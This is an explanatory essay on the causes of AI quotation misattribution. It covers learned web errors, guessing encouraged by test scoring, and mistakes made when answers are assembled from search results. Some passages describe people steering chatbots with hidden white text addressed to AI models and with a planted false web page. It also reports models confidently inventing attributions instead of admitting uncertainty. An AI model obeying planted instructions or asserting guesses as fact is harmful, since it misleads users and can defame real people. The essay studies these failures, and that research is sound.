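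Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, found this scanning error in two articles from the 1950s. They also found the term in Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019, where it was apparently a mistranslation, since the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

They then gave several models snippets of the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently produced the nonsense term, while the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. In one test of GPT-3.5, the 17 most likely completions all contained the term.

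A model is unlikely to produce the same meaningless phrase on its own, so the experiment is strong evidence that several models learned an error from published text. The evidence that the error reached them through Common Crawl is weaker. Snoswell and colleagues named Common Crawl as the "most likely vector" after comparing what is known about each model's training data, and they did not report finding the phrase there. GPT-3 was trained on Common Crawl and GPT-2 was not, but GPT-3 is also more than 100 times larger, so it may have memorised more. The test also cannot show whether the models learned the phrase from the scanned articles or the Iranian papers.

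Completing a snippet is also very different from believing it, as researchers define belief. The models reproduced a string of words in a setting that made it likely. Similarly, a model might finish "As Einstein said, insanity is" with the usual sentence, but this would not show how it would answer if someone asked whether Einstein really said it.

The other well-known case concerns a living person, the journalist Kevin Roose. In February 2023 he published a disturbing conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, and the story went viral. In The New York Times' *How Do You Change a Chatbot's Mind?* (2024), Roose writes that other chatbots later seemed to turn against him. Readers sent him screenshots for months. In an extract on Longreads, he says that a version of Llama 3, released more than a year after the Sydney story, answered the question "How do you feel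 about Kevin Roose these days?" with several bitter paragraphs that ended "I hate Kevin Roose."

Roose theorized that the models had trained on coverage of the episode and learned to associate his name with Sydney's demise. The web developer Bjarnason offers a more mundane explanation, that the model was repeating hostile things people had written about Roose online. Both explanations attribute the hostility to the training text, but they differ on which text caused it and why.

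The evidence doesn't show which of them is right, and it doesn't firmly establish that training text was responsible at all. Meta has not released Llama 3's corpus, so outsiders can't search it for the source. The question itself also encourages an emotional answer. Roose has only screenshots from people who had noticed something odd. A fair test would ask the model the question many times, about Roose and about other journalists of similar prominence, and compare the results.

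Roose's attempt to repair his reputation points to a different mechanism. According to The Decoder's *New York Times writer exposes how AI models can be fooled*, he added invisible white text to his website telling AI models to portray him favourably. Within days, chatbots were praising him, though Roose said this might be a coincidence. He had also planted a false claim that he had won a Nobel Peace Prize for building orphanages on the moon. ChatGPT mentioned the claim but called it humorous and untrue.

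Developers don't retrain their models on a journalist's website within days, so the chatbots almost certainly read the hidden text while answering. That makes this part of the story good evidence about retrieval, but very weak evidence of how Llama 3 came to write that it hated him.

### Searching the training text for a misquotation

Researchers can do better with models whose training data is public. The main tool is infini-gram, a search engine for collections of trillions of tokens. Liu and colleagues explain that it uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted in dictionary order by the text that starts there. All copies of "insanity is doing the same thing" are therefore next to each other in the list. The program finds the first and last copies by repeatedly halving the list, then calculates the number of copies from their places in it. Searching 4.6 trillion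 tokens this way takes about 42 halvings. Infini-gram can also combine search terms, so a researcher can count how often the sentence occurs together with Einstein's name.

OLMoTrace uses the same index but starts from a model's answer. It shows at most ten documents for each matching phrase, chosen at random if there are more. A reader can use these to check whether a strange quotation has any source in the corpus, and often to find the web page it came from, but working out what share of pages credit Einstein requires infini-gram's full counts.

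Both tools match exact wording, which is a problem for garbled quotations. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) shows this with computer code. OLMoTrace did well on very short snippets, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens with renamed variables, it scored 30 to 45 points below a competing method at ranking the true source first. Each changed name broke the match into short pieces that many documents shared. A misquotation with one altered word would cause the same problem, so a researcher would have to search for every known variant.

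Several teams have traced wrong answers, though not misquotations, to training text. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) examined 1,592 factual questions that an 8-billion-parameter model got wrong, using a method that estimates which training passages most influenced an answer. For 28.5 percent of the errors, the researchers found a passage that supported the model's answer. Many of those answers were actually correct, such as calling Ricky Gervais an actor when the answer key listed "comedian". So fewer than 28.5 percent of the answers were both false and supported by a passage. Most of the other errors looked like guesses from partial information.

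In HALoGEN, the results depended heavily on the subject. One test looked for the names of non-existent software packages that models had told programmers to use. For OLMo, the only model in this test with a public corpus, 28 of 73 false names occurred in the training data, often as the name of something else, such as a file inside a project. But when models described meetings that never took place between historical figures, the two names rarely appeared together in even one document. And when Llama models gave a US senator the wrong school or university, the right one was commonly in C4, a public web corpus that the researchers used in place of Llama's unpublished data.

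These results count against the view that learned errors explain most misattributions, but not against the narrower claim that models learn popular misquotations. This is because a great many web pages repeat the line about insanity, while few discuss a senator's imaginary university.

*Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) is the closest thing to a template for testing the claim that models repeat the web's errors. It examines where chatbots got the habit of denying that they have inner experiences. One possible source was the web, which now contains many chatbot transcripts. The researchers counted telltale phrases in two web-scale corpora, the Pile and Dolma, and in the much smaller sets of example conversations that developers use to turn a text predictor into an assistant. "As an AI language model" was absent from the Pile and occurred 0.28 times per billion tokens in Dolma, but at least 2,398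 times per billion in the example conversations. The habit also did not grow while the OLMo 2 model trained on four trillion tokens of mostly web text. Both results suggest that the habit came from the developers' examples rather than the web.

The same steps would work for a misquotation. A researcher would count the documents in an open corpus that attribute the line to each name, excluding those that mention the attribution only to debunk it. The researcher would then measure the probability that the model gives each name under many different wordings, at several points during training. If the 900-in-1,000 account is right, the model's probability for the false name should rise and fall with that name's share of the documents across a few dozen misquotations. A model that merely attributes clever remarks to famous people would give Einstein a higher probability whatever his share.

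No published study appears to have compared, for even one misquotation, the share of web pages that credit each person with the probability a model assigns to that person. *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models* counts authors' names in Dolma, but the researchers did not trace the models' wrong answers back to the text. Even a close match between page shares and probabilities would show only a correlation. To show cause, researchers would have to train the same model with and without the pages containing the error, or add a false attribution to the training data and test whether the model repeats it.

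## The view that models invent what they do not know

The opposing view is that most misattributions are guesses, not repetitions of a false source. On this view, the model hasn't learned who made the statement, and its training has made it more likely to give a plausible name than to answer "I don't know".

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make the fullest argument for this view in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They accept that models repeat falsehoods from their training text, but argue that models would produce falsehoods even if every sentence in that text were true. In one example of misattribution, they asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama, without web search, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different title and year, all of them wrong. It is unlikely that the web contains three false titles for his dissertation and that each chatbot learned a different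 one.

### Facts that appear only once

A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would never produce a falsehood, and neither would one that only recited true sentences from its corpus. Both would be bad at predicting new text, which is the goal of the first stage of training. Researchers call the model that stage produces a base model.

Kalai and colleagues link a base model's errors to the simpler task of sorting true statements from false ones. Suppose half the statements in a set are true and half are random but plausible falsehoods, and we label a statement true whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. They prove that, for a well-calibrated model, the share of falsehoods in its own output is at least about twice the share of statements that this procedure mislabels. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, which let them tell good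 spelling from bad. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if the corpus never mentions someone's birthday, the model cannot pick the true date from the 364 false ones, and any date it gives will almost certainly be wrong.

The researchers then estimate how often a model will encounter a fact that its corpus lacks, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the plants in a botanist's large sample belong to species that appear in it only once, about a fifth of the next plants the botanist finds should belong to new species. Similarly, if 20 percent of the birthday statements in a corpus are the only mention of a person's birthday, a base model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

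This is the singleton bound. In full, it says that with a probability of at least 99 percent,

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*.

*N* is the number of training examples, and *s* is the share of them that are singletons, meaning examples whose question is answered only once in the corpus. *m* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays, and *δ* measures how badly calibrated the model is. The correction terms matter for small collections. With *s* = 0.2 and *δ* = 0, the floor is about 19 percent for a billion birthday statements but less than 8 percent for a million.

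The bound depends on several conditions:

- Each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the others, so knowing one person's birthday doesn't help with anybody else's.
- There is only one way to write each answer.
- The training text contains no errors, and users ask questions in the same proportions as the corpus does.
- The model is well calibrated, or *δ* will cancel out the floor.

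The researchers expect error rates to be higher still if the text contains falsehoods or states facts in many different ways. Their argument for a minimum error rate relies mainly on the model being calibrated. Training on text prediction tends to produce calibration because it pushes the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the text. Adding honest "I don't know" answers to the corpus wouldn't remove the minimum, because a calibrated model declines to answer only about as often as its training text does.

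Kalai and Vempala had proved a simpler version, without questions or abstentions, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). Miao and Kearns tested the relationship in controlled simulations in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025). Errors rose roughly in line with the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data. When they gave extra weight to about 6 percent of the training examples, the model became less calibrated and in some cases made half as many errors. That fits the theory, in which calibration leads to more errors.

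The bound applies less neatly to quotations than to birthdays. A sentence's style, period and subject narrow down who could have written it, so a model can do better than chance on a line it has never seen. Many of the quotations that models get wrong are also not singletons. A typical AttriBench quotation had dozens of Google results. Search results don't show how often a quotation appears in the training corpus, but it seems unlikely that most of these quotations appeared there only once.

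In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), which revises their argument, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues concede a similar problem with references to books and articles. The bound predicts few errors because most publications appear in several places online, but models have often invented references. They suggest that the network itself may be at fault, because it stores titles less reliably than a database would. The theorem shows that models can err without any false source, but imperfect memory probably explains many of the wrong names in AttriBench.

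### Tests that reward guessing

The further training that turns a base model into a chatbot could teach it to say "I don't know". Errors are avoidable at this stage. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a program that answered a fixed set of questions from a database and gave that reply to everything else would never hallucinate.

The researchers say models keep guessing because of how developers score them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 40 percent sure that Mark Twain wrote a line can expect 0.4 points for naming Twain and none for declining to answer. Even a guess with a 1 percent chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". Of the ten popular tests the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the other gave only partial credit.

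A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Suppose that a right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a number between 0 and 1. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, the expected score from answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

This is greater than zero when *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*. Multiplying out gives *p* − *pt* > *t* − *pt*, which simplifies to *p* > *t*. So answering is worthwhile only when the model's confidence is above *t*.

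If *t* is 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 80 percent sure can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. One that is 70 percent sure can expect 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points and should decline. (The 2025 preprint gives the penalty for this case as 2, a slip that the 2026 version corrects.)

The scoring rule can reverse a ranking of models. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6 percent of questions right and 76.8 percent wrong, and almost never declined. The newer GPT-5-mini got 16.0 percent right and 20.8 percent wrong, and declined the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone. With a penalty of 3 points for each wrong answer, o4-mini would average −2.10 points per question and GPT-5-mini −0.46, both below the zero a model would get by declining every question.

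GPT-5-mini also mostly declined questions it would have got wrong. When Kalai and colleagues told it that only correct answers would earn credit, it answered nearly every question. The share of questions it got right rose by 5.8 percentage points and the share it got wrong by 55.9, so only about 9 percent of the additional answers were right, compared with 43 percent of the answers it had given before this instruction. The model evidently had some usable information about whether it could answer correctly.

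This is good evidence that common tests favor guessing, but it doesn't show that the tests caused models to guess. Showing that would require training the same model under both scoring rules and comparing the results, but Kalai and colleagues tested only finished models.

### How a familiar name can set off an answer

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found some of this information inside Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and dropped the rest.

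They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at any moment. Some features were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones, across all four subjects. The main known-name feature responded to LeBron James and the film *12 Angry Men*. The main unknown-name feature responded to Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist, and to "20 Angry Men".

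To test whether these features affect the answers, the researchers turned them up in the chat version of the smaller model. Turning up the unfamiliar-name feature made the model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and one about a well-known basketball player. Removing that feature's influence from the weights sharply reduced refusals. Turning up the familiar-name feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss. The larger Gemma model and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B showed similar but weaker effects.

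The tool learned its features from the base model, which had not been trained to refuse anything. Chatbot training therefore seems to have used a signal that was already in the base model.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which declines to answer by default. Features that represent being unable to answer stay active unless features for a familiar name suppress them. When the researchers asked the model for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy didn't write. According to the researchers, his name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal even though the model couldn't recall any of his papers.

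A signal that tracks the name rather than the particular fact will fail most often for moderately well-known people. The model declines to discuss people whose names it doesn't recognize, and its training data contains a great deal about Einstein. Many academics, local politicians and journalists fall in between, because the model recognizes their names but its training data contains few of their statements. This is an inference from the mechanism, since neither team tested quotations, and newer models have replaced the ones they studied.

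### The right words under the wrong name

The invented part of a misattribution can be just the speaker's name. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) gave chatbots ordinary writing tasks and searched 10 terabytes of web text for exact matches with their output. Some of the matches were quotations, and the researchers checked a few by hand to see whether the chatbot had credited the right person.

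When asked for a news article about the founding of OpenAI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote one that quoted Elon Musk as saying that the goal was to advance digital intelligence for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Those words come from OpenAI's founding statement. The model had stored them accurately but attributed them to the wrong speaker.

A second article from the same prompt correctly credited this sentence to OpenAI. The two articles also disagreed about who said another line from the statement, on how hard it is to fathom the benefits of human-level AI. One credited Sam Altman, and the other appeared to credit Greg Brockman. If the model had learned from the web that Musk said the first sentence, we would expect it to credit him more consistently. More likely, the model named whichever founder seemed to fit, because news articles usually quote named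 people.

Aerni and colleagues searched for matching text, not for pages that credit it to Musk, so they can't rule out that such a page exists. They present only six quotations, picked by hand, so the sample can't give an error rate. Four of the attributions were right, one was ambiguous and one was wrong.

Still, the case shows that models also invent things about famous people. The singleton bound is based on counts of facts rather than names, and a corpus can contain millions of mentions of Musk but very little about who spoke one particular sentence in 2015.

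### Half-remembered references

Researchers can use academic references to measure how a model can recall a work but not who wrote it. In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1, without web access, for five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics and checked all 100 references by hand. Fifteen were entirely correct, and 17 matched no existing paper. The other 68 referred to real papers but had some details wrong, although Niimi had instructed the model to leave a field blank if it was unsure.

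Niimi used each paper's Google Scholar citation count as a rough measure of how often its details appear in training text. Among the references to real papers, accuracy rose with the logarithm of that count, with a correlation of 0.75. Each tenfold increase in citations added about 0.2 to a similarity score on which a perfect match is 1. Scores for the most-cited third of the papers also varied around the trend only about a third as much as scores for the least-cited third.

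According to Niimi, the model starts to shift from making up references to recalling them when a paper has around 90 citations, and its recall is almost perfect at about 1,250. The second figure is weaker than it sounds, because it is the lowest citation count among the references that were almost perfect. Niimi also prints four faulty references to papers with more citations than that. The model got the year and place of publication wrong for one paper with 12,218 citations.

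The model reproduced some parts of a reference more accurately than others. As citations rose, accuracy improved first for titles and first authors. It started to improve for co-authors and journals only at around 1,000 citations, and accuracy for the year didn't depend on citations. For "Switch Transformers", which had 3,143 citations, the model gave the right title but left out two of the three authors and added four people who didn't write it.

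Fame didn't prevent every error. The model credited Ian Goodfellow and several of his real co-authors with "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives", which doesn't exist. Niimi thinks the model merged two much-cited Goodfellow papers, whose titles are nearly identical, with surveys of the same subject. If so, the error arose because the model had memorized too many similar papers, rather than too few.

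Niimi tested one model on papers from one field, so the thresholds won't apply to quotations. Models may well also remember quotations unevenly, because every copy of a quotation repeats its words, while many copies leave out the speaker or name someone else. A model would then learn the words before it learns who said them, as Claude seems to have done with OpenAI's founding statement.

### Telling invention from imitation

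If models mostly invent misattributions, these should be most common where the training text has the least information, usually about little-known people and obscure remarks. The wrong answer should also change from one sample to the next, because the model has no stored answer and produces one of many plausible ones. Models from different companies should give different answers, and a search of the training text should not find the false claim.

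Learned misattributions should look quite different. They should mostly concern famous people, because people online misquote them again and again. They should be stable from sample to sample and recur in models from different companies, as "vegetative electron microscopy" did, because those models learn from much of the same text.

The evidence on fame fits the view that models invent what they do not know. Models do worse on less famous people in AttriBench, and smaller models, which know less about people, mostly make more errors on PersonQA. The false embezzlement claim in the American lawsuit Walters v. OpenAI was also about a lesser-known person, a radio host. However, when a model misattributes a statement, the little-known person is often the original speaker, whose words the model has failed to learn, and the person wrongly credited can be as famous as Musk.

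Direct evidence also shows that many errors change between samples. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times to give Adam Kalai's birthday if it knew it, and got three different wrong dates. For the 2026 version of their paper, they had four leading models answer all 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice. Each model then compared its two answers and withheld them if they were inconsistent. The published scores imply the following error rates.

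| Model | Wrong answers before the check (%) | Wrong answers after the check (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 44 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 47 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30 | 20 |

For three of the models, about two-thirds of the errors disappeared, as we would expect if most of them were guesses. For Claude Opus 4.5, only about a third did. The remaining errors could be learned falsehoods or cases where the model made the same guess twice. SimpleQA covers all kinds of short factual questions, so the proportions may be different for quotations.

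Stability is also an imperfect test of whether a model learned an error or invented it. If 60 percent of the web pages that quote a line credit it to Twain and 40 percent to Einstein, a model that has learned both credits may alternate between them, and its errors will look like guesses. A model that has never seen a certain joke about politicians, on the other hand, might credit it to Twain every time because no other name seems nearly as likely. That error would look learned, since it is stable and involves a famous man, even though no page contained it.

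Researchers could measure how often this happens by writing a few hundred new aphorisms in the style of well-known wits, checking that none appears online, and asking models who said each one. If a model kept naming the same person for a line, it could not have learned that attribution from the web.

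## The view that errors arise when an answer is assembled from search results

Learned and invented misattributions both come from a model's weights. But many chatbots now search the web before they answer, and they misattribute some statements even when the correct attribution is on a page they have just found. On this view, the main problem today is how chatbots read and combine documents.

In May or June 2025, Lithuanian journalists asked ChatGPT about the minerals deal that Ukraine and the United States had signed a few weeks earlier. ChatGPT credited President Volodymyr Zelensky with calling the deal "balanced and fair". The words belonged to Yulia Svyrydenko, then Ukraine's economy minister, and the article that ChatGPT cited named her correctly. The deal was too recent for the model to have learned a popular misquotation about it in training, and the model had no need to guess, because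 the right name was in the article. The case comes from the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study of how chatbots answer questions about the news. (The EBU is the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters.)

The same reasoning applies to anything a living person has said after the model's training text ends. The model can find these remarks only by searching, so its weights can't contain a false version of them.

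### Where attribution breaks

Products differ, and companies publish few details, but a search-based answer usually takes five steps. The system turns the user's question into search queries. A search engine returns a ranked list of pages. The system puts the full text or excerpts of some of these pages in the model's input. The model writes an answer using both that text and its weights. The system also adds links to the answer, either during the writing or afterwards.

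Small failure rates add up over these steps. If each of the five steps preserved a correct attribution 97 percent of the time, and the steps failed independently, all five would succeed about 86 percent of the time (0.97⁵), and about one attribution in seven would be wrong.

The search may return a page that contains an error, such as an essay that credits Einstein with the insanity line, and the model would then repeat the error. The search may also return comedy. When French journalists asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, it relied on a comedy segment from Radio France, presented the segment as reporting and misquoted a line from it.

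Entity conflation, the merging of facts about two people, happens easily when they share a name. The search engine returns pages about both, and the excerpts may leave out the middle name, employer or date that would separate them. The model then writes a single biography that, for example, attributes another man's criminal record to a surgeon. Each sentence may match the page linked to it, so a reader who checks the links one at a time could find nothing wrong. American plaintiffs have sued over AI answers about them in Battle v. Microsoft (which concerns a namesake) and Keene v. Google. The broadcasters asked mostly about world news and famous people, so their results can't show how often this happens to ordinary people.

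A reporter's paraphrase can turn into a quotation. ChatGPT told Radio-Canada's journalists that Justin Trudeau had described American tariffs as a "stupid trade war". Trudeau had said, "It's a very stupid thing to do", but several news outlets reported that he had denounced a "stupid" trade war. Radio-Canada's reviewer thought the error probably came from those reports. The "rough men" line attributed to Orwell also went from paraphrase to quotation, but over several years and through several writers.

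A model can attribute one person's view to another in the same way. Suppose an article quotes a critic who says that a senator "would let criminals walk free". If the excerpt starts after the critic's name, the charge reads like the senator's own position, and the model may report it as one. The broadcasters didn't count this error separately, but they found several cases in which a chatbot credited a news organisation with the opinion of somebody it had interviewed. Gemini, for example, credited the Belgian broadcaster VRT with financial economist Tom Simonts's view that the AI revolution would not have happened without Nvidia.

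Finally, the linked source may not support the sentence. Perplexity wrote that the German news programme *Tagesschau* "describes Orbán's rule as authoritarian and illiberal", but the report it cited didn't contain that description. In another answer, Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's site about Musk's salute and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, Musk had not made one.

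### What the broadcasters measured

The BBC ran the first test in December 2024 and published it in February 2025. According to Nieman Lab, the BBC gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity access to its website, asked them about the news and told them to use BBC articles where possible. BBC journalists who knew the subjects reviewed the 362 answers and found significant problems in 51 percent. Among answers that cited the BBC, 19 percent introduced factual errors. Of the quotations that the chatbots attributed to BBC articles, 13 percent differed from the article's wording or did not appear in it.

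Organisations had their views misreported too. Research Live's *BBC research finds ‘significant issues’ over accuracy of AI responses* gives the example of Gemini stating that the NHS, Britain's public health service, advises smokers to quit by methods other than vaping. The NHS does recommend vaping as a way to quit smoking.

For the larger study, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of the same four chatbots. They chose questions their audiences had searched for and did not try to trick the chatbots. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45 percent. Poor sourcing was the most common problem, found in 31 percent of answers, followed by inaccuracy in 20 percent and missing context in 14 percent. In 6 percent of answers, the chatbot seriously confused opinion with fact or credited an opinion to the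 wrong party.

Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotations, 12 percent had significant errors in the quotations. Gemini had the highest rate, 20 percent of 290 answers, and Copilot the lowest, 4 percent of 190. The journalists checked both the wording and the speaker, but the EBU and BBC report one combined rate, so the share with the wrong speaker is unknown.

This 12 percent is a share of answers, while the BBC's earlier 13 percent was a share of quotations. If an answer contains two quotations and each has a 6 percent chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.94², or about 12 percent. The error rate per quotation could therefore have fallen even though the two figures are similar. A better comparison uses only the BBC's own ratings from the two rounds.

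| Share of BBC-rated answers with significant problems | December 2024 (%) | May–June 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Any problem | 51 | 37 |
| Accuracy | 31 | 25 |
| Context | 22 | 13 |
| Telling opinion from fact | 12 | 3 |

The second round covered only 237 answers. The overall drop of 14 points is unlikely to be due to chance, but the 6-point drop in accuracy could be. The two rounds also used different questions, and the second probably included fewer fast-moving stories, which are hard for chatbots. But the BBC used paid versions of three of the chatbots in the first round and free ones in the second.

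The broadcasters don't appear to have published a later round. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the October 2025 figures in July 2026, although the companies had replaced the models by then.

The journalists were also judging how chatbots treated their own employers' work, and the broadcasters are campaigning for more control over how that work is used. The prompts may have caused some errors. Each prompt included an instruction to use a particular broadcaster's sources, and Gemini often responded with phrases such as "according to CBC News" without linking to anything from CBC. Incorrect or unverifiable attributions of this kind appeared in 54 percent of Gemini's answers and in no more than 4 percent of any other chatbot's. People who ask a question without such an instruction would probably see fewer of them.

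Individual cases are more informative than the rates about what causes misattribution. When a quotation is missing from the cited page, the model may have taken it from another page, recalled it from training or made it up, and the broadcasters couldn't tell which. There is stronger evidence that the error arose in assembling the answer when the cited page has the correct version, as with the Zelensky answer. In another such case, Perplexity changed a British union leader's phrase "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions" inside quotation marks. Even these cases aren't proof, because a link doesn't show that the relevant passage was in the model's input.

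They also don't rule out a role for stored knowledge. Zelensky is much more famous than Svyrydenko, and a model that loses track of the speaker might substitute the name it associates most strongly with Ukraine. The error would then combine words from the search results with a wrong name from the model's weights.

### Finding the source of a passage

*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in March 2025 by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, tested the search step more directly. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave eight AI search tools an excerpt from each article, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. They used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original among its first three results.

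The tools answered more than 60 percent of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Perplexity had the lowest error rate, 37 percent, and Grok 3 the highest, 94 percent. These figures probably include answers that named the right article but gave a bad link, since 154 of Grok 3's 200 citations led to error pages. A closer measure of misattribution is how often a tool credited an excerpt to the wrong source, which DeepSeek did for 115 of its 200 excerpts.

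Some publishers block AI companies from copying their sites, but this explains only part of the failure. Half the publishers allowed Google's crawler for Gemini, but Gemini gave only one completely correct answer. No publisher blocked Copilot, which still declined more questions than it answered.

ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles, expressed doubt in only 15 answers and never declined to answer. That resembles the guessing that Kalai and colleagues describe, since a model whose search fails has no more information than if it hadn't searched. Some errors in search-based answers are therefore inventions that the search failed to prevent.

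The test has clear limits. The Tow Center ran each query once, on tools that are now almost two years old. It measured whether the tools credited text to the right publication, not whether they identified who had spoken. Few people use chatbots to identify excerpts, though the task is similar to checking where a quotation came from.

### When one page is enough

Early in 2026, the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain published a page on his own website with the made-up claim that he was a champion hot dog eater. In an interview for Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he says that ChatGPT and Google were repeating it within 24 hours. Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026) adds that Gemini also repeated the claim, but Anthropic's Claude did not.

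The claim almost certainly reached the answers through search, not training, as with the hidden text on Kevin Roose's website. This is the clearest evidence that a chatbot can repeat a web page's new falsehood about a real person without having been trained on it.

Germain's case was also an easy one, because nobody else had written about hot-dog eating among technology reporters and the chatbots had no conflicting page to consider. When Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published her own page claiming the title, the chatbot still named Germain. He thinks this was mainly because other pages had repeated his claim by then, including his own BBC article, which said it was false. This leaves open how a chatbot chooses between conflicting pages. Roose's hidden claim to a Nobel Peace Prize was less successful than Germain's, since ChatGPT mentioned it but called it untrue.

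These are anecdotes, without records of how many times anyone asked or how the questions were worded. They do suggest that people with little written about them are most at risk of these errors. A false page about a local councillor may be the only page that answers the question, whereas there are thousands of other pages about Einstein.

### A source's name in front of a false claim

A false statement on a web page often comes with a source, as in "according to *The Wall Street Journal*". Mao, Kaushik and colleagues (2026), in *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies*, tested whether such a phrase makes models more likely to accept the claim. They collected 82,000 false claims, such as that the Backstreet Boys formed in 1998. About 47,000 were on popular culture, politics and history, and the rest were on science. The researchers gave three models each claim with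 no source, with a source picked at random, and with a source that suited the subject. A fourth model, GPT-4.1, judged whether each response contained a hallucination.

| Model | No source (%) | Random source (%) | Suitable source (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 24 | 64 | 61 |
| Mistral-7B | 35 | 53 | 46 |
| Falcon-7B | 62 | 78 | 71 |

Adding a source raised the rate for every model, most of all for GPT-4o-mini, which had been the most accurate without one. A random source had more effect than a suitable one. If a source's effect on the models depended on its authority, we would expect a medical journal to have less effect than a music magazine on answers about pop music.

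The judge, GPT-4.1, may explain this. It couldn't look anything up, and in the examples that Mao and colleagues print, it accepted a response with a plausible false citation and marked one with an implausible citation as a hallucination. Judging this way would inflate the rates for random sources. The judge was also only 75 percent accurate on a separate test, so the exact figures are not very reliable, though the 37-point rise for GPT-4o-mini with suitable sources is hard to attribute to the judge alone.

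The experiment doesn't show that a source's reputation caused the effect, because the sources ranged from *The Lancet* to PopCulture.com and the researchers give no separate results by reputation. They also placed the claims directly in the prompt, tested older and mostly small models, and did not single out claims about people. The result still matters for search-based answers, because a page that falsely cites a newspaper may persuade a model more than one that cites nothing, and the model may repeat the newspaper's name along with the claim.

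### Searching also corrects errors

The main objection to this view is that search removes more errors than it adds. In the AttriBench study, models that had failed on most quotations attributed nearly all of them correctly when the prompt included the right author. OpenAI also reported far lower error rates for GPT-5 with browsing than in its PersonQA results, though the two tests used different questions.

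In a more recent test, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, put 30 questions based on false propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). One question was why Ukraine had bombed Kyiv's Pechersk Lavra monastery, which Russia had shelled in June 2026. Every chatbot caught the error. The attack was only about two months old, so the chatbots probably got the facts by searching and used them to reject the false premise.

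The chatbots did better than the search engines overall, but the AI summaries above search results did worse, according to Huo (2026) in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*. Both kinds of product can draw on web pages, so access to the web can't by itself explain the difference. Accuracy about events doesn't guarantee accuracy about who holds a view. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, describes chatbots that got facts right but still failed on context. A critic's charge gets reported as the senator's own position when its context is lost.

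Search can also lead a chatbot to give a wrong answer where it would once have given none. The EBU and BBC cite a NewsGuard finding that chatbots declined 31 percent of its questions in August 2024 and none in August 2025, after they had begun searching the web. Over the same year, the rate at which they gave false information nearly doubled. NewsGuard attributed the increase partly to the chatbots answering questions they would previously have declined. Chatbots could therefore make more false statements about a person they once declined to discuss, even if they had become more accurate about everybody else.

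Researchers could measure both effects by asking the same questions about real people's statements three times, once with search off, once with search on, and once with the correct page supplied. Search would have corrected any answer that changed from wrong to right when it was turned on, and introduced an error in any that changed from right to wrong. Answers that stayed wrong even with the correct page supplied would be reading errors. Nobody appears to have published such a test. Researchers would need to report results for old quotations and recent remarks separately, because a search for the insanity line can find a page that debunks it, while a remark misreported yesterday may not have been corrected anywhere.

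## Whether repetition counts for more than the source

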